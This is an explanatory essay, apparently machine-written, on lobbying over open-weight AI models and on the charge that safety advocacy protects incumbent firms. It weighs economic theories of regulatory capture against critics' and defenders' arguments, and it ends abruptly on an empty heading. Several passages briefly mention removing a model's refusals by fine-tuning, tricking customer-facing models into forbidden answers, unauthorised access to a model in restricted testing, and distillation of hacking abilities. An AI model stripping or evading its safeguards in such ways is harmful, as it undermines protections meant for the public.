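# Lobbying over open-weight AI models and the charge that AI safety advocacy serves incumbents

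## Open-weight models, release rules and regulatory capture

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek have released models this way. Developers of closed models keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Governments in the United States, Europe and China have written or considered rules that affect both kinds, and companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations lobby over these rules.

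Some companies that sell access to closed models have asked for rules that would also apply to open-weight models, or restrict them more than closed ones. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which regulation serves a regulated industry or firm instead of the public. They add that AI safety research and advocacy provides the justification for these rules. Some defenders reply that the safety case should be judged on its merits, regardless of who profits. Others think the AI industry gets its way mostly by weakening rules, not by seeking stricter ones.

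### What a developer gives away

A language model consists of a program and a long list of numbers, called weights. The program turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them layer after layer using the weights, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them slightly to improve the predictions. Much of the money spent on a model goes to training, and anyone who has the finished weights can avoid that expense.

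Users of a closed model send each question to servers that the developer controls. The developer can log or refuse the question, cut off the customer, correct the model quickly or withdraw it. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine or on the servers of a hosting company the user chooses, so the developer doesn't see how it is used.

People often loosely call open-weight models "open source". Programmers can read source code, and an open-source licence lets them study it, change it and pass it on. Weights are not readable in that way. A user can alter a model's behaviour by training it further, but cannot reconstruct how the developer made it without the data and the training code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that many "open" releases leave out both. David Atkinson's *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025)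 sorts developers on this basis. It puts the Allen Institute for AI (where he used to be in-house counsel), EleutherAI and Hugging Face in a "mostly open" camp, and Meta, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI in a "mostly closed" one, although all five have published weights. Most of the policy dispute is about the weights, because they are enough to run and repurpose a model.

A developer cannot recall a published model, because copies spread to private machines within hours and releasing a corrected version does not change them. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can remove those refusals by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new examples. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal, and cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for something else. Licences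 can forbid misuse, but developers have little means of enforcing them. Chinese researchers, for example, allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Özcan and colleagues also acknowledge that, as of July 2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. Irreversibility makes a mistaken release more harmful, but whether a given release is a mistake depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other tools.

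### The commercial stake

A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, spends heavily before it sells anything. It recovers the money by charging more for each query than the query costs to run. Open-weight models reduce that margin. Once a good model is free to download, any firm with suitable chips can sell access to it. Because these firms all offer the same model, they compete on price until they charge little more than the cost of computation. A closed developer can then charge extra only for what its own model does better.

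How much extra a closed developer can charge depends on how much better its model is. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A customer who needs the best model will pay more for a lead of that size, while a customer who summarises invoices probably won't. So a closed developer stands to gain from almost anything that delays, degrades or removes open competitors, whether or not it helped cause it.

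Atkinson doubts that open weights threaten the large firms much, arguing that open releases have left the existing oligopoly in place. He also lists commercial motives for openness, including reputation, market position and lighter legal treatment, so companies that publish weights have interests to lobby for as well.

### Release rules, from light to heavy

A release rule is any legal condition on publishing, selling or using a model. The table lists them roughly from those that open-weight developers can meet most easily to those they cannot meet at all.

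| Rule | What it demands | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer reports on training, tests or safety plans | Slight; the report can go out with the weights |
| Pre-release testing | The developer checks for dangerous abilities before release | Greater than for closed models, since tests have to allow for later fine-tuning and no correction reaches old copies |
| Audit | Outsiders examine the developer's tests and procedures | Adds expense and delay, which a small team feels most |
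| Liability for modified copies | The developer answers for harm done with versions that others altered | Severe; an open developer cannot watch or stop the alterations |
| Licensing | The developer needs permission to train or release | A regulator can refuse because release is irreversible |
| Procurement ban | Public bodies, and sometimes their contractors, may not use certain models | Removes customers but leaves publication lawful |
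| Trade blacklisting | Firms may not deal with a named developer, or only with a permit | Suppliers and hosts may drop the developer; public copies keep circulating |
| Outright ban | Nobody may publish, host or use the models in question | Ends lawful release, though private copies are hard to police |

The order is debatable in places. A procurement ban aimed at one company doesn't affect other companies' open models, whereas broad liability for modified copies could persuade all developers to stop publishing weights. A rule can also be worded neutrally but affect developers unequally. For example, a law might require every developer to be able to shut down any copy of its model, which closed developers can already do but open-weight developers never could.

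Much also depends on whom a rule covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish rules that attach to a model, to a use of it, or to the company behind it. Their example of a model-based rule is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered models above a compute threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, and a later amendment added the condition that training cost at least $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against "critical harms", which meant certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

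Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is a poor and worsening proxy for danger. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the rules based on a company's total spending on AI research or computation. This matters for open-weight models because a spending trigger would cover large companies and exempt small laboratories, whether or not they release their models' weights.

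Two further measures affect open weights without regulating their release. The first, export controls on advanced chips, limits how much computation foreign developers can buy, and so how strong a model they can train and give away. The second is action against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers (with the worked reasoning, if the teacher shows it), and trains a "student" model to produce the same answers. The student gains part of the teacher's ability for much less than the teacher cost to build. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is over rivals who distil a company's model through a paid account, against the seller's terms, and may then publish the student's weights. Closed developers can block accounts and sue, or ask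 governments for penalties.

People disagree about which of these requests count as lobbying against open weights. The narrowest definition covers only requests for rules that single out published weights. A broader one covers any rule that open developers find harder to comply with, and the broadest adds chip controls and limits on distillation, since both reduce the supply of strong free models. A company that backs disclosure laws and chip controls but has never asked for a limit on release is lobbying against open weights under the broadest definition but not the narrowest.

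Proposals from outside the companies raise the same difficulty. Özcan and colleagues say they want to secure open innovation, not restrict it, yet they would have developers open a model only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. That puts the burden of proof on developers who want to release a model, and a critic could fairly call it a restriction. Atkinson asks only that open developers obey the same law as everyone else, except for a safe harbour for non-profit research. But the safe harbour requires developers to limit access to verified researchers, and a model with gated access is no longer open-weight in the sense used here.

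### Regulation as something firms want

The idea that companies might seek out regulation comes mainly from *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that an industry can use the state's power to coerce to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices.

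Stigler's theory is most relevant to AI where it explains why firms so often prefer control over entry to cash from the government. If the government pays every oil refiner, more people will refine oil, and each will get a smaller share. Control over entry keeps the gains with the existing firms. Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek it.

Stigler's example of how diligently regulators use their power over who can enter a market is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which was set up in 1938 and decided who could fly the main domestic routes. By the time he wrote in 1971, it had not let a single new trunk airline start. The example illustrates entry-barrier capture, the kind of capture that produces more regulation, which incumbents can bear and rivals cannot.

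Stigler observed that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, against 3.8 per cent for the largest. His article therefore doesn't support the view that regulation always favours the biggest firms. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he didn't use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, a magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists his famous sentence first among the article's weaknesses, as an overclaim.

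In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites Stigler in arguing that laws written specially for AI will entrench "Big Tech", because large firms are the best organised of the interests that shape such laws. He would rely mostly on general law on fraud, negligence and contract.

Sam Peltzman, another economist in Stigler's tradition, offers a softer version of the argument. According to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a Conversable Economist blog post on his reappraisal, Peltzman holds that rules which do good on balance can still damage competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and many small banks closed under the Dodd-Frank reforms that followed the financial crisis. If he is right, a rule that burdens small developers more heavily may be a result of capture, but it may also be a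 sensible safety rule.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman 1983), a working paper circulated by the US Federal Trade Commission, gave the standard explanation of why a company would ask for a rule that costs it money too. A firm that sells below cost to ruin its competitors loses money immediately and hopes to recover it later. Raising competitors' costs is profitable immediately, because they cut output and the price rises, even if none of them leaves the market. Salop and Scheffman list product standards and other government regulation among the ways to raise those costs, and they note that a mandatory standard may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

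Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm sells whatever demand the fringe leaves over. Now some measure raises everyone's costs. The dominant firm gains if, at its old level of output, the price it can charge goes up by more than its own average cost does. For a small change, the model implies a price rise of

Δp = ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

where ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers' demand and the fringe's supply respond to price. Take invented figures: a share of 60 per cent, ε of 0.5 and εₛ of 2. A rule that adds a dollar to the rivals' cost per unit then lifts the price by about 62 cents. The dominant firm comes out ahead as long as the rule adds less than 62 cents to its own.

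The gain shrinks as customers become more willing to switch, and it disappears when demand is perfectly elastic. So a domestic rule would do little for a closed developer whose customers could easily switch to a model the rule doesn't cover. The formula also fits some AI rules better than others. A safety report costs about the same whether a model answers a thousand questions or a billion, so requiring one barely affects marginal cost. It instead raises average costs, the other mechanism in Salop and Scheffman's paper, which drives some small firms out and deters others from entering. A ban on release is cruder than either mechanism because it takes the free model away from every host at once.

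### Bootleggers and Baptists

Neither Stigler nor Salop and Scheffman said much about people who support a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle added them to the account in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, also published in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. As a government economist in the 1970s, he had set out to teach regulators what their rules cost. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he might succeed in getting rid of them.

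Yandle explained the idea with the laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut down competitors one day a week. Regulators liked the closing rule because it was easy to administer. Yandle thought such efforts did best where there was a real public concern to address.

Critics in the dispute over open weights cast safety advocates as the Baptists and closed developers as the bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's theory of regulation. The comparison is suggestive, but people infer more from it than it supports. The theory does not require the two groups to conspire or even like each other, or the Baptists to be dupes. Most importantly, the bootlegger's profit has no bearing on whether alcohol does harm. Yandle himself called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists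 in Retrospect*.

### What would prove capture

Because nearly every rule helps somebody, a search for winners will nearly always find one. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss made this the starting point of a sterner approach. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, fault Stigler and many of his successors for reading the purpose of a rule from its effects. They define capture as a result or process in which regulation is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To establish it, they ask for three things:

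1. a defensible account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that others could show it to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that an industry had a motive or benefited is not enough to satisfy the third requirement. Carpenter and Moss regard the Civil Aeronautics Board as probably the American case that comes closest to meeting the standard, but even there they call the proof of effective industry action elusive. The evidence for other textbook examples is weaker. Their concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, reports a study of the Federal Radio Commission, which refused to widen the broadcast band in 1927. Scholars had long attributed the refusal to the quiet influence of existing stations, but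 the study found essentially no evidence of this, and found that listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the refusal.

Carpenter and Moss also extended the idea to a case Stigler had neglected, in which an industry influences policy to get less regulation than the public interest calls for, through weak rules, weak enforcement or none. They call this corrosive capture. One way to achieve it is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss suspected that industry pressure of this kind had become considerably more common than pressure for new rules, but they were judging American regulation in general, before a frontier AI industry existed.

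Carpenter and Moss allow that activists who value a good such as safety more than the public does could capture a regulation, as regulated firms can. Safety groups could therefore be accused of capture in their own right. Carpenter and Moss also discuss cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's way of thinking until they can hardly imagine another, and they hold it to the same standard of proof.

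The right response to regulatory capture depends on how strong it is. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the rule still does more good than harm despite the industry's influence, and the remedy is then to repair the rule. Scrapping it is justified only when capture is strong, meaning that the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Carpenter and Moss complain that writers on capture tend to go straight from diagnosing it to recommending deregulation, and Dickinson's argument about AI is open to that complaint.

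Each part of the test is awkward to apply to open weights. The first requires a view on how much danger a release adds and how much good it does, which is mostly what the two sides disagree about. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one might infer the public interest from statutes a legislature has passed, but this is little help while people are arguing over what the statute should be. The second part requires policy to have changed, so a restrictive bill that failed cannot be a case of entry-barrier capture, even if its sponsors were self-serving, though its defeat might be a case of corrosive capture.

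Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, that the industry knowingly push regulation away from the public interest, is probably the hardest to meet. Read strictly, it clears a closed developer whose managers believe open release is dangerous, even if they also profit from restricting it. Lobbying records can show what a company asked for, but they seldom show what its managers believed. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but they prefer that error because careless accusations are much more common. They intend the standard for scholars and acknowledge that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to judge on inconclusive data.

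## The charge that safety advocacy protects incumbents

Critics who think AI safety rules favour the leading companies argue that the predicted catastrophes are speculative, but that fear of them has persuaded politicians to consider licences, audits and limits on release. In their view, the companies that talk most about the danger are already ahead and can afford the lawyers and compliance staff that such rules require, while start-ups and universities can't. The leading companies also keep their weights private, so they need not worry about copies altered by others, whereas a developer that publishes its weights can't control what others do with them. The critics conclude that safety rules would leave a powerful technology with a few firms, which they think is more dangerous than letting many people have it.

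The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued along these lines in June 2023, and the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun did so that autumn. *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, a 2025 paper by Thomas Metcalf in the academic journal AI and Society, took up the question. That year David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the developer Anthropic of capture. Critics make different versions of the charge, and each needs different evidence. Some allege that companies knowingly exaggerate the danger. Others describe a coalition of sincere advocates and self-interested companies, or incentives that favour alarming claims even if everyone who makes them believes them.

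### Companies that exaggerate knowingly

Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, came close to alleging deception in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) notes that he named no company. Another Business Insider article summarised his view as an accusation of lying, which goes further than the words it quoted.

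In a post that DailyAI reproduced, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, of lobbying on a massive scale and attempting regulatory capture. He told the Financial Times, in an interview that Today in the Markets reposted, that they wanted capture "under the guise of AI safety". But in the same interview he attributed their demands to a "superiority complex", a belief that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely, which would make them arrogant, perhaps, but not dishonest.

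To prove deception, a critic would need evidence, such as internal emails, forecasts or testimony from former staff, that executives privately thought the danger much smaller than they said in public. Andreessen suggests watching what executives do, since those who warn about AI are also building it. But a developer who believes somebody will build the technology anyway, and would rather get there first, would do the same.

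The most suggestive remark comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Fortune (2023) quotes him on why the company had turned against open-sourcing its work. He predicted that publishing powerful AI would come to look obviously unwise, but said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition. So commercial motives weighed heavily in OpenAI's decision to keep its models closed. But the remark doesn't show that he exaggerated the danger, and someone using safety as a pretext would be unlikely to volunteer it.

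Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had worked at Google, offered himself as a counterexample to Ng. He said he had left the company so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. His departure is decent evidence that he was sincere, but it is little evidence of whether the companies were.

The accusation came from the White House on 14 October 2025, when Sacks replied on X to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. He compared AI to a mysterious creature that people would have to understand before they could tame it. According to 404 Media, he wanted AI companies to be transparent about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.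 *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes Sacks's reply that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the charge, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

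Clark's essay is weak evidence for both of Sacks's claims, one about intent and the other about cause. It shows that a senior person at Anthropic wanted the public to be afraid, but he said so openly and gave his reasons. His appeal for transparency is also compatible with disclosure rules, which open-weight developers can meet fairly easily. On cause, McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, counted more than 1,000 AI bills in Congress and the fifty states a month before Sacks's post. Anyone who holds one company principally responsible for that many bills has to show that it influenced a good many of them, or at least the ones that caused the harm.

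### A coalition that needs no conspiracy

The charge is easier to believe when it alleges a coalition than when it alleges a deception, because most members of a coalition can be honest. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, Andreessen (2023) applies Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI. He thinks the Baptists are true believers and the bootleggers are people who stand to profit from regulation. He says the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive, and that this can happen even when the Baptists are right. The R Street Institute, a think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

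LeCun told Hinton that he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer who had warned about extinction, were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models.

Andreessen's main precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. He says reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law and have since grown much larger. McCune, writing for the same firm, adds that more than a thousand community banks have closed since the law passed. Neither separates the law's effect from that of mergers, which had been reducing the number of small American banks for decades. But the example does suggest how a critic could test for capture. If a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers has captured a rule, the finished rule should differ from what the Baptists asked for in ways that suit the bootleggers. In AI, a critic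 can compare the advocates' proposals with later drafts and check which companies asked for the changes. If the advocates got what they wanted and a company merely agreed with them, the company was an ally, and if the large closed developers fought the bill, they weren't acting as bootleggers.

That comparison requires identifying the bootleggers. In July 2023 Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel", and a16z declined to tell Fortune (2023) which companies he meant. McCune says that advocacy groups take money from large philanthropic networks and from "legacy corporations" that gain from stifling competition, but he doesn't identify the corporations either. The investor Bill Gurley was a little more specific in a talk that Fortune (2023) covered. He showed an article about Altman urging the Senate to regulate AI, and said that incumbents were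 disparaging open source because they knew it was their biggest threat.

Andreessen also uses "bootlegger" more broadly than Yandle did. He says that anyone who receives a salary or grant to foster panic about AI is probably a bootlegger, including professional safety researchers, who he says are "paid to be doomers". Yandle's bootleggers profited because the law closed their competitors on Sundays. A safety researcher earns no more if Meta stops publishing weights, but may still depend on funders who care about catastrophe, which is a different kind of interest. If being paid to hold a view is enough to discredit it, the views of a16z's policy staff are discredited too. McCune writes that the firm built its policy and political programme to stand up for entrepreneurs, and these include the founders of companies it invests in.

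### Incentives that select for alarm

Suppose researchers disagree about whether releasing a certain model is dangerous. A closed developer hires people who share its outlook and sends them to brief officials. Donors who fear catastrophe fund researchers who fear it too, and journalists call whoever gives the most vivid warning. After a few years, officials hear mostly from worried people, although nobody has lied or changed their mind.

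In a 2024 letter in his newsletter, The Batch, Ng wrote that companies that train large models had pushed governments to put heavy burdens on competitors, including developers of open-weight models. He said this gave some AI scientists and developers a direct incentive to create fear. Nathan Lambert, a researcher and newsletter writer, makes a gentler point about Anthropic in *6 months to live for open models* (2026). He says he doesn't blame its employees for absorbing a culture of extra concern for safety, but that such a culture is easy to absorb when many of them are on course to become very rich.

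This seems the most plausible version of the charge, but it is also the easiest to assert without evidence. A proper test would check whether people's views on open release change after they join a closed developer, or whether reassuring findings are harder to fund than alarming ones. It would also have to examine the interests of those who favour open release. LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away, and Andreessen and Ng both run funds that invest in AI start-ups. Lambert thinks the pressures are unequal, because closed developers lobby far more effectively and open models lack a central economic champion. That may be right, though a16z's political programme suggests that open developers have some well-funded supporters.

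Carpenter and Moss probably wouldn't count this kind of selection as capture, because their definition requires the industry to act with intent. The closest category in their scheme is cultural capture.

### Extinction and present harms

Some critics of corporate power accept much of this account but draw a different lesson. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal and chief adviser to the AI Now Institute, called belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech uses to promote products and strengthen its position. She and others say that talk of hypothetical dangers distracts from copyright theft and lost jobs. LeCun similarly complained that it distracts from worker exploitation and data theft, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in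 *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that, judging by past technologies, whoever controls a technology is a bigger danger than the technology itself.

These critics are awkward allies for Andreessen. In one essay he dismisses fears about inequality, job losses and harmful speech along with fears about extinction, while Whittaker argues that the real harms get too little attention.

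The claim that warnings of extinction distract from immediate harms can be tested. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This counts against the idea that public concern about one risk crowds out concern about another. It is weaker evidence about legislators, whose time is limited. The same post says the campaign group ControlAI used warnings of extinction to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians. Parliamentary agendas would be a better place than opinion surveys to look for signs that those warnings displace other issues.

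Companies can also use safety work to avoid regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes protective technologies that firms deploy partly to shape their own oversight, and that serve as workarounds for regulation. If so, safety work can help incumbents by reducing regulation, which is the opposite of what Andreessen fears.

### From profit to a bad rule

A warning can be true even if the company that gives it profits from it. At most, the profit motive makes the warning less informative, and only if the company might have given it without a real danger. It doesn't weaken evidence from people with no financial stake. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain release is dangerous. If the company would warn her with 90 per cent probability whether or not the danger was real, its warning should leave her estimate at 10 per cent. If it would warn with 90 per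 cent probability when the danger was real and 45 per cent when it wasn't, her estimate should rise to about 18 per cent. A self-interested warning may therefore be no evidence of danger, but it is evidence of safety only if the company is more likely to warn when a release is safe than when it is dangerous.

A critic who argues that a rule is bad because a company profits from it also needs to show that the rule does the public more harm than good.

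Andreessen accepts some of this. He writes that it isn't enough to impugn people's motives and that one should consider their arguments on the merits. On extinction, he argues that AI is mathematics and code and is not alive, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. He also objects that believers offer no testable hypothesis. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from another venture capital firm, says that he mostly psychoanalyses his opponents and packs several questionable assumptions into the little he says about the danger itself. Ng also argued on the merits. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he described fears of catastrophe as "vastly overhyped".

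Andreessen's passage on misuse matters more for open weights. He agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, but argues that the harmful acts are already illegal, that defenders can use AI too, and that nobody could stop the spread of mathematics and code without totalitarian controls. These arguments are about marginal risk and whether a rule would work, so their validity doesn't depend on who profits from the rule.

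### Howard's argument from effects

Jeremy Howard, of the AI research group fast.ai, tries to supply the missing premise about harm to the public. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), his essay, responds to a white paper called "Frontier AI Regulation" and to the European Parliament's draft of the EU AI Act, both of which would set standards for developing models and enforce them. His argument goes roughly like this:

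1. Nobody can ensure that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, any more than they could with a computer or a pen.
2. The only way to rule out misuse is therefore to stop people from using models directly, and to let them have only a narrow service such as ChatGPT.
3. Those with full access, such as staff at the companies that host the models, then have an enormous advantage over everyone else.
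4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people who want that advantage will train their own models or steal existing ones, so it will belong to the very rich and the unscrupulous.
5. Large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.
6. Rules on developing models could therefore make things much worse, perhaps irreversibly.

Howard doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may become catastrophically powerful, so his opponents can't dismiss him for ignoring the danger.

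The argument's weakest step is from the first premise to the second. The step holds if a regulator insists on ruling out all misuse, but a regulator who only wants to make harm less likely could require tests or a published safety plan and still allow release. Howard himself favours disclosure rules and rules on high-risk applications. His argument is therefore much stronger against licensing and bans than against lighter release rules.

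The third premise is fairly solid, though the size of the advantage depends on how many companies have such models and how far their public services lag behind what staff can use. The fourth supports Howard's case less than it seems to, because open release also gives the model to the unscrupulous, who no longer need to steal it. Everyone else gets the model too, but whether that makes people safer depends on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Howard points to cyber-security, where broad participation has helped people find and counter threats. That lesson may not carry over to biological weapons, because patching software is quick and cheap compared with, say, vaccinating a population.

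### Lambert on distillation

Lambert applies the charge to a particular campaign. In July 2026 he wrote that the dispute over distillation had become largely "a regulatory capture campaign". Anthropic had accused Chinese developers of using paid access to its models to train their own. One can set out his reasoning as follows:

1. Anthropic leads the campaign, with blog posts and letters to representatives that recommend policies and offer minimal technical evidence.
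2. It is effectively asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States.
3. A ban would give Anthropic much greater economic security and wreck the American businesses that host, adapt and build on those models.
4. If Anthropic's technology is as powerful as it says, it should be able to secure its own programming interface.
5. A campaign is regulatory capture if the only solutions on offer massively benefit the organisations behind it.
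6. The government should therefore do nothing for now and let the companies enforce their own terms.

Anyone with the posts and letters can check the first premise. If the evidence in them is thin, officials should ask for more before acting. Lambert also complains that Anthropic recommends policies instead of presenting its information neutrally, but most lobbyists do the same, and he urges supporters of open models to lobby too.

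The second premise depends on the word "effectively". Lambert reasons that products built on open models need those models to keep improving, so cutting off the Chinese ones would ruin the business. That explains why a ban would hurt, but not why Anthropic's requests amount to one. Penalties for customers who break the terms of service, or sanctions on a single developer, would fall well short of a ban. Lambert himself expected that the executive order then under discussion would most likely cover only Chinese-origin models and government use. Only the wording of Anthropic's requests can settle whether they amount to a ban.

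The third premise is convincing but incomplete. Removing cheap substitutes should let closed developers charge more, as Salop and Scheffman's model predicts. But Anthropic would share the gain with OpenAI, Google and any American company that publishes weights. Lambert wants Microsoft and Meta to release strong open models soon. If they did, Anthropic's customers would have alternatives, and Anthropic would gain less from a ban on Chinese models.

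The fourth premise conflates the ability to build a very capable model with the ability to tell a distiller's questions from an ordinary customer's, which can be difficult, especially if the distiller spreads them over many accounts. Lambert's own examples suggest that security is hard. People still trick models behind customer interfaces into answering forbidden requests, and members of a Discord group got into Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, while it was in a restricted private test. If security is that hard, leaving enforcement to the companies isn't very reassuring either. Lambert is more convincing when he says that a company with a truly dangerous capability shouldn't offer it through an interface that customers can query directly. That remedy would cost Anthropic money without restricting its competitors, so Anthropic's willingness to adopt it would be a fair test of its sincerity.

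The fifth premise again relies on the unsupported inference that a rule is bad because a company profits from it. Lambert accepts that Anthropic should try to protect its intellectual property. He also thinks there is probably a meaningful worry that Chinese laboratories will distil Mythos's hacking abilities into an open model. A narrow measure against that could both serve the public and enrich Anthropic. When he wrote, the executive order had only been reported unofficially, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard he had found at most attempted capture.

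Lambert has a better argument against a ban, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. If the United States banned a model and China did not, criminals could still download it, while law-abiding American companies and defenders would lose it. The argument is strongest for criminals who have their own hardware. But the most capable open models can have more than a trillion parameters, and few criminals own enough chips to run one. A ban might therefore still make misuse harder by stopping American hosting companies from offering these models.

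## The defence that the safety case stands whoever profits

Defenders of AI safety rules mostly accept that closed developers could profit from them, and respond with arguments that vary widely in strength. They say that people worried about advanced AI before these companies existed, that many who worry have nothing to gain, and that a warning can be true whoever gives it. They also say that the proposed rules burden the largest developers first, and that a company interested only in money would ask for no rules at all.

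### A worry older than the companies

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the problem, *Superintelligence*, in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed. By 2016, when nobody was selling access to a large language model, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was working on AI risks (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

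This history rules out the crudest version of the charge, that the companies invented the fear to protect a product. But companies could later have hired and promoted the people whose worries suited them. Good's argument was also about how to control a machine, not who should be allowed to copy one. Using it to justify a limit on open weights requires showing that particular models are dangerous and that keeping their weights private would help.

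Amodei's beliefs and his company's interests are also hard to separate, because he thinks Anthropic's success makes AI safer. He wants the company to start a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them. He says this works better if Anthropic is the leading company, though he admits being ahead also speeds up the field. Someone who sincerely holds this view will tend to see a rule that helps Anthropic as good for the public.

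### People with nothing to sell

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known example of a worried scientist who gave up a company job, and some of Anthropic's harshest critics also share its fears. After Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering in October 2025, the journalist Albergotti (2025) wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", an impression based on his long experience of corporate spin. He also cited Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were genuinely concerned but called its mission hypocritical. Shapira complained that a safety-minded company makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build the technology.

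It would be odd for Anthropic's mouthpieces to say this, and outsiders who hold the view show that one can hold it without being paid by a closed developer. But the coalition version of the charge already assumes that the advocates are sincere. Agreement among outsiders is also weaker evidence than their number suggests if they read the same essays and rely on the same few experiments.

### Arguments and testimony

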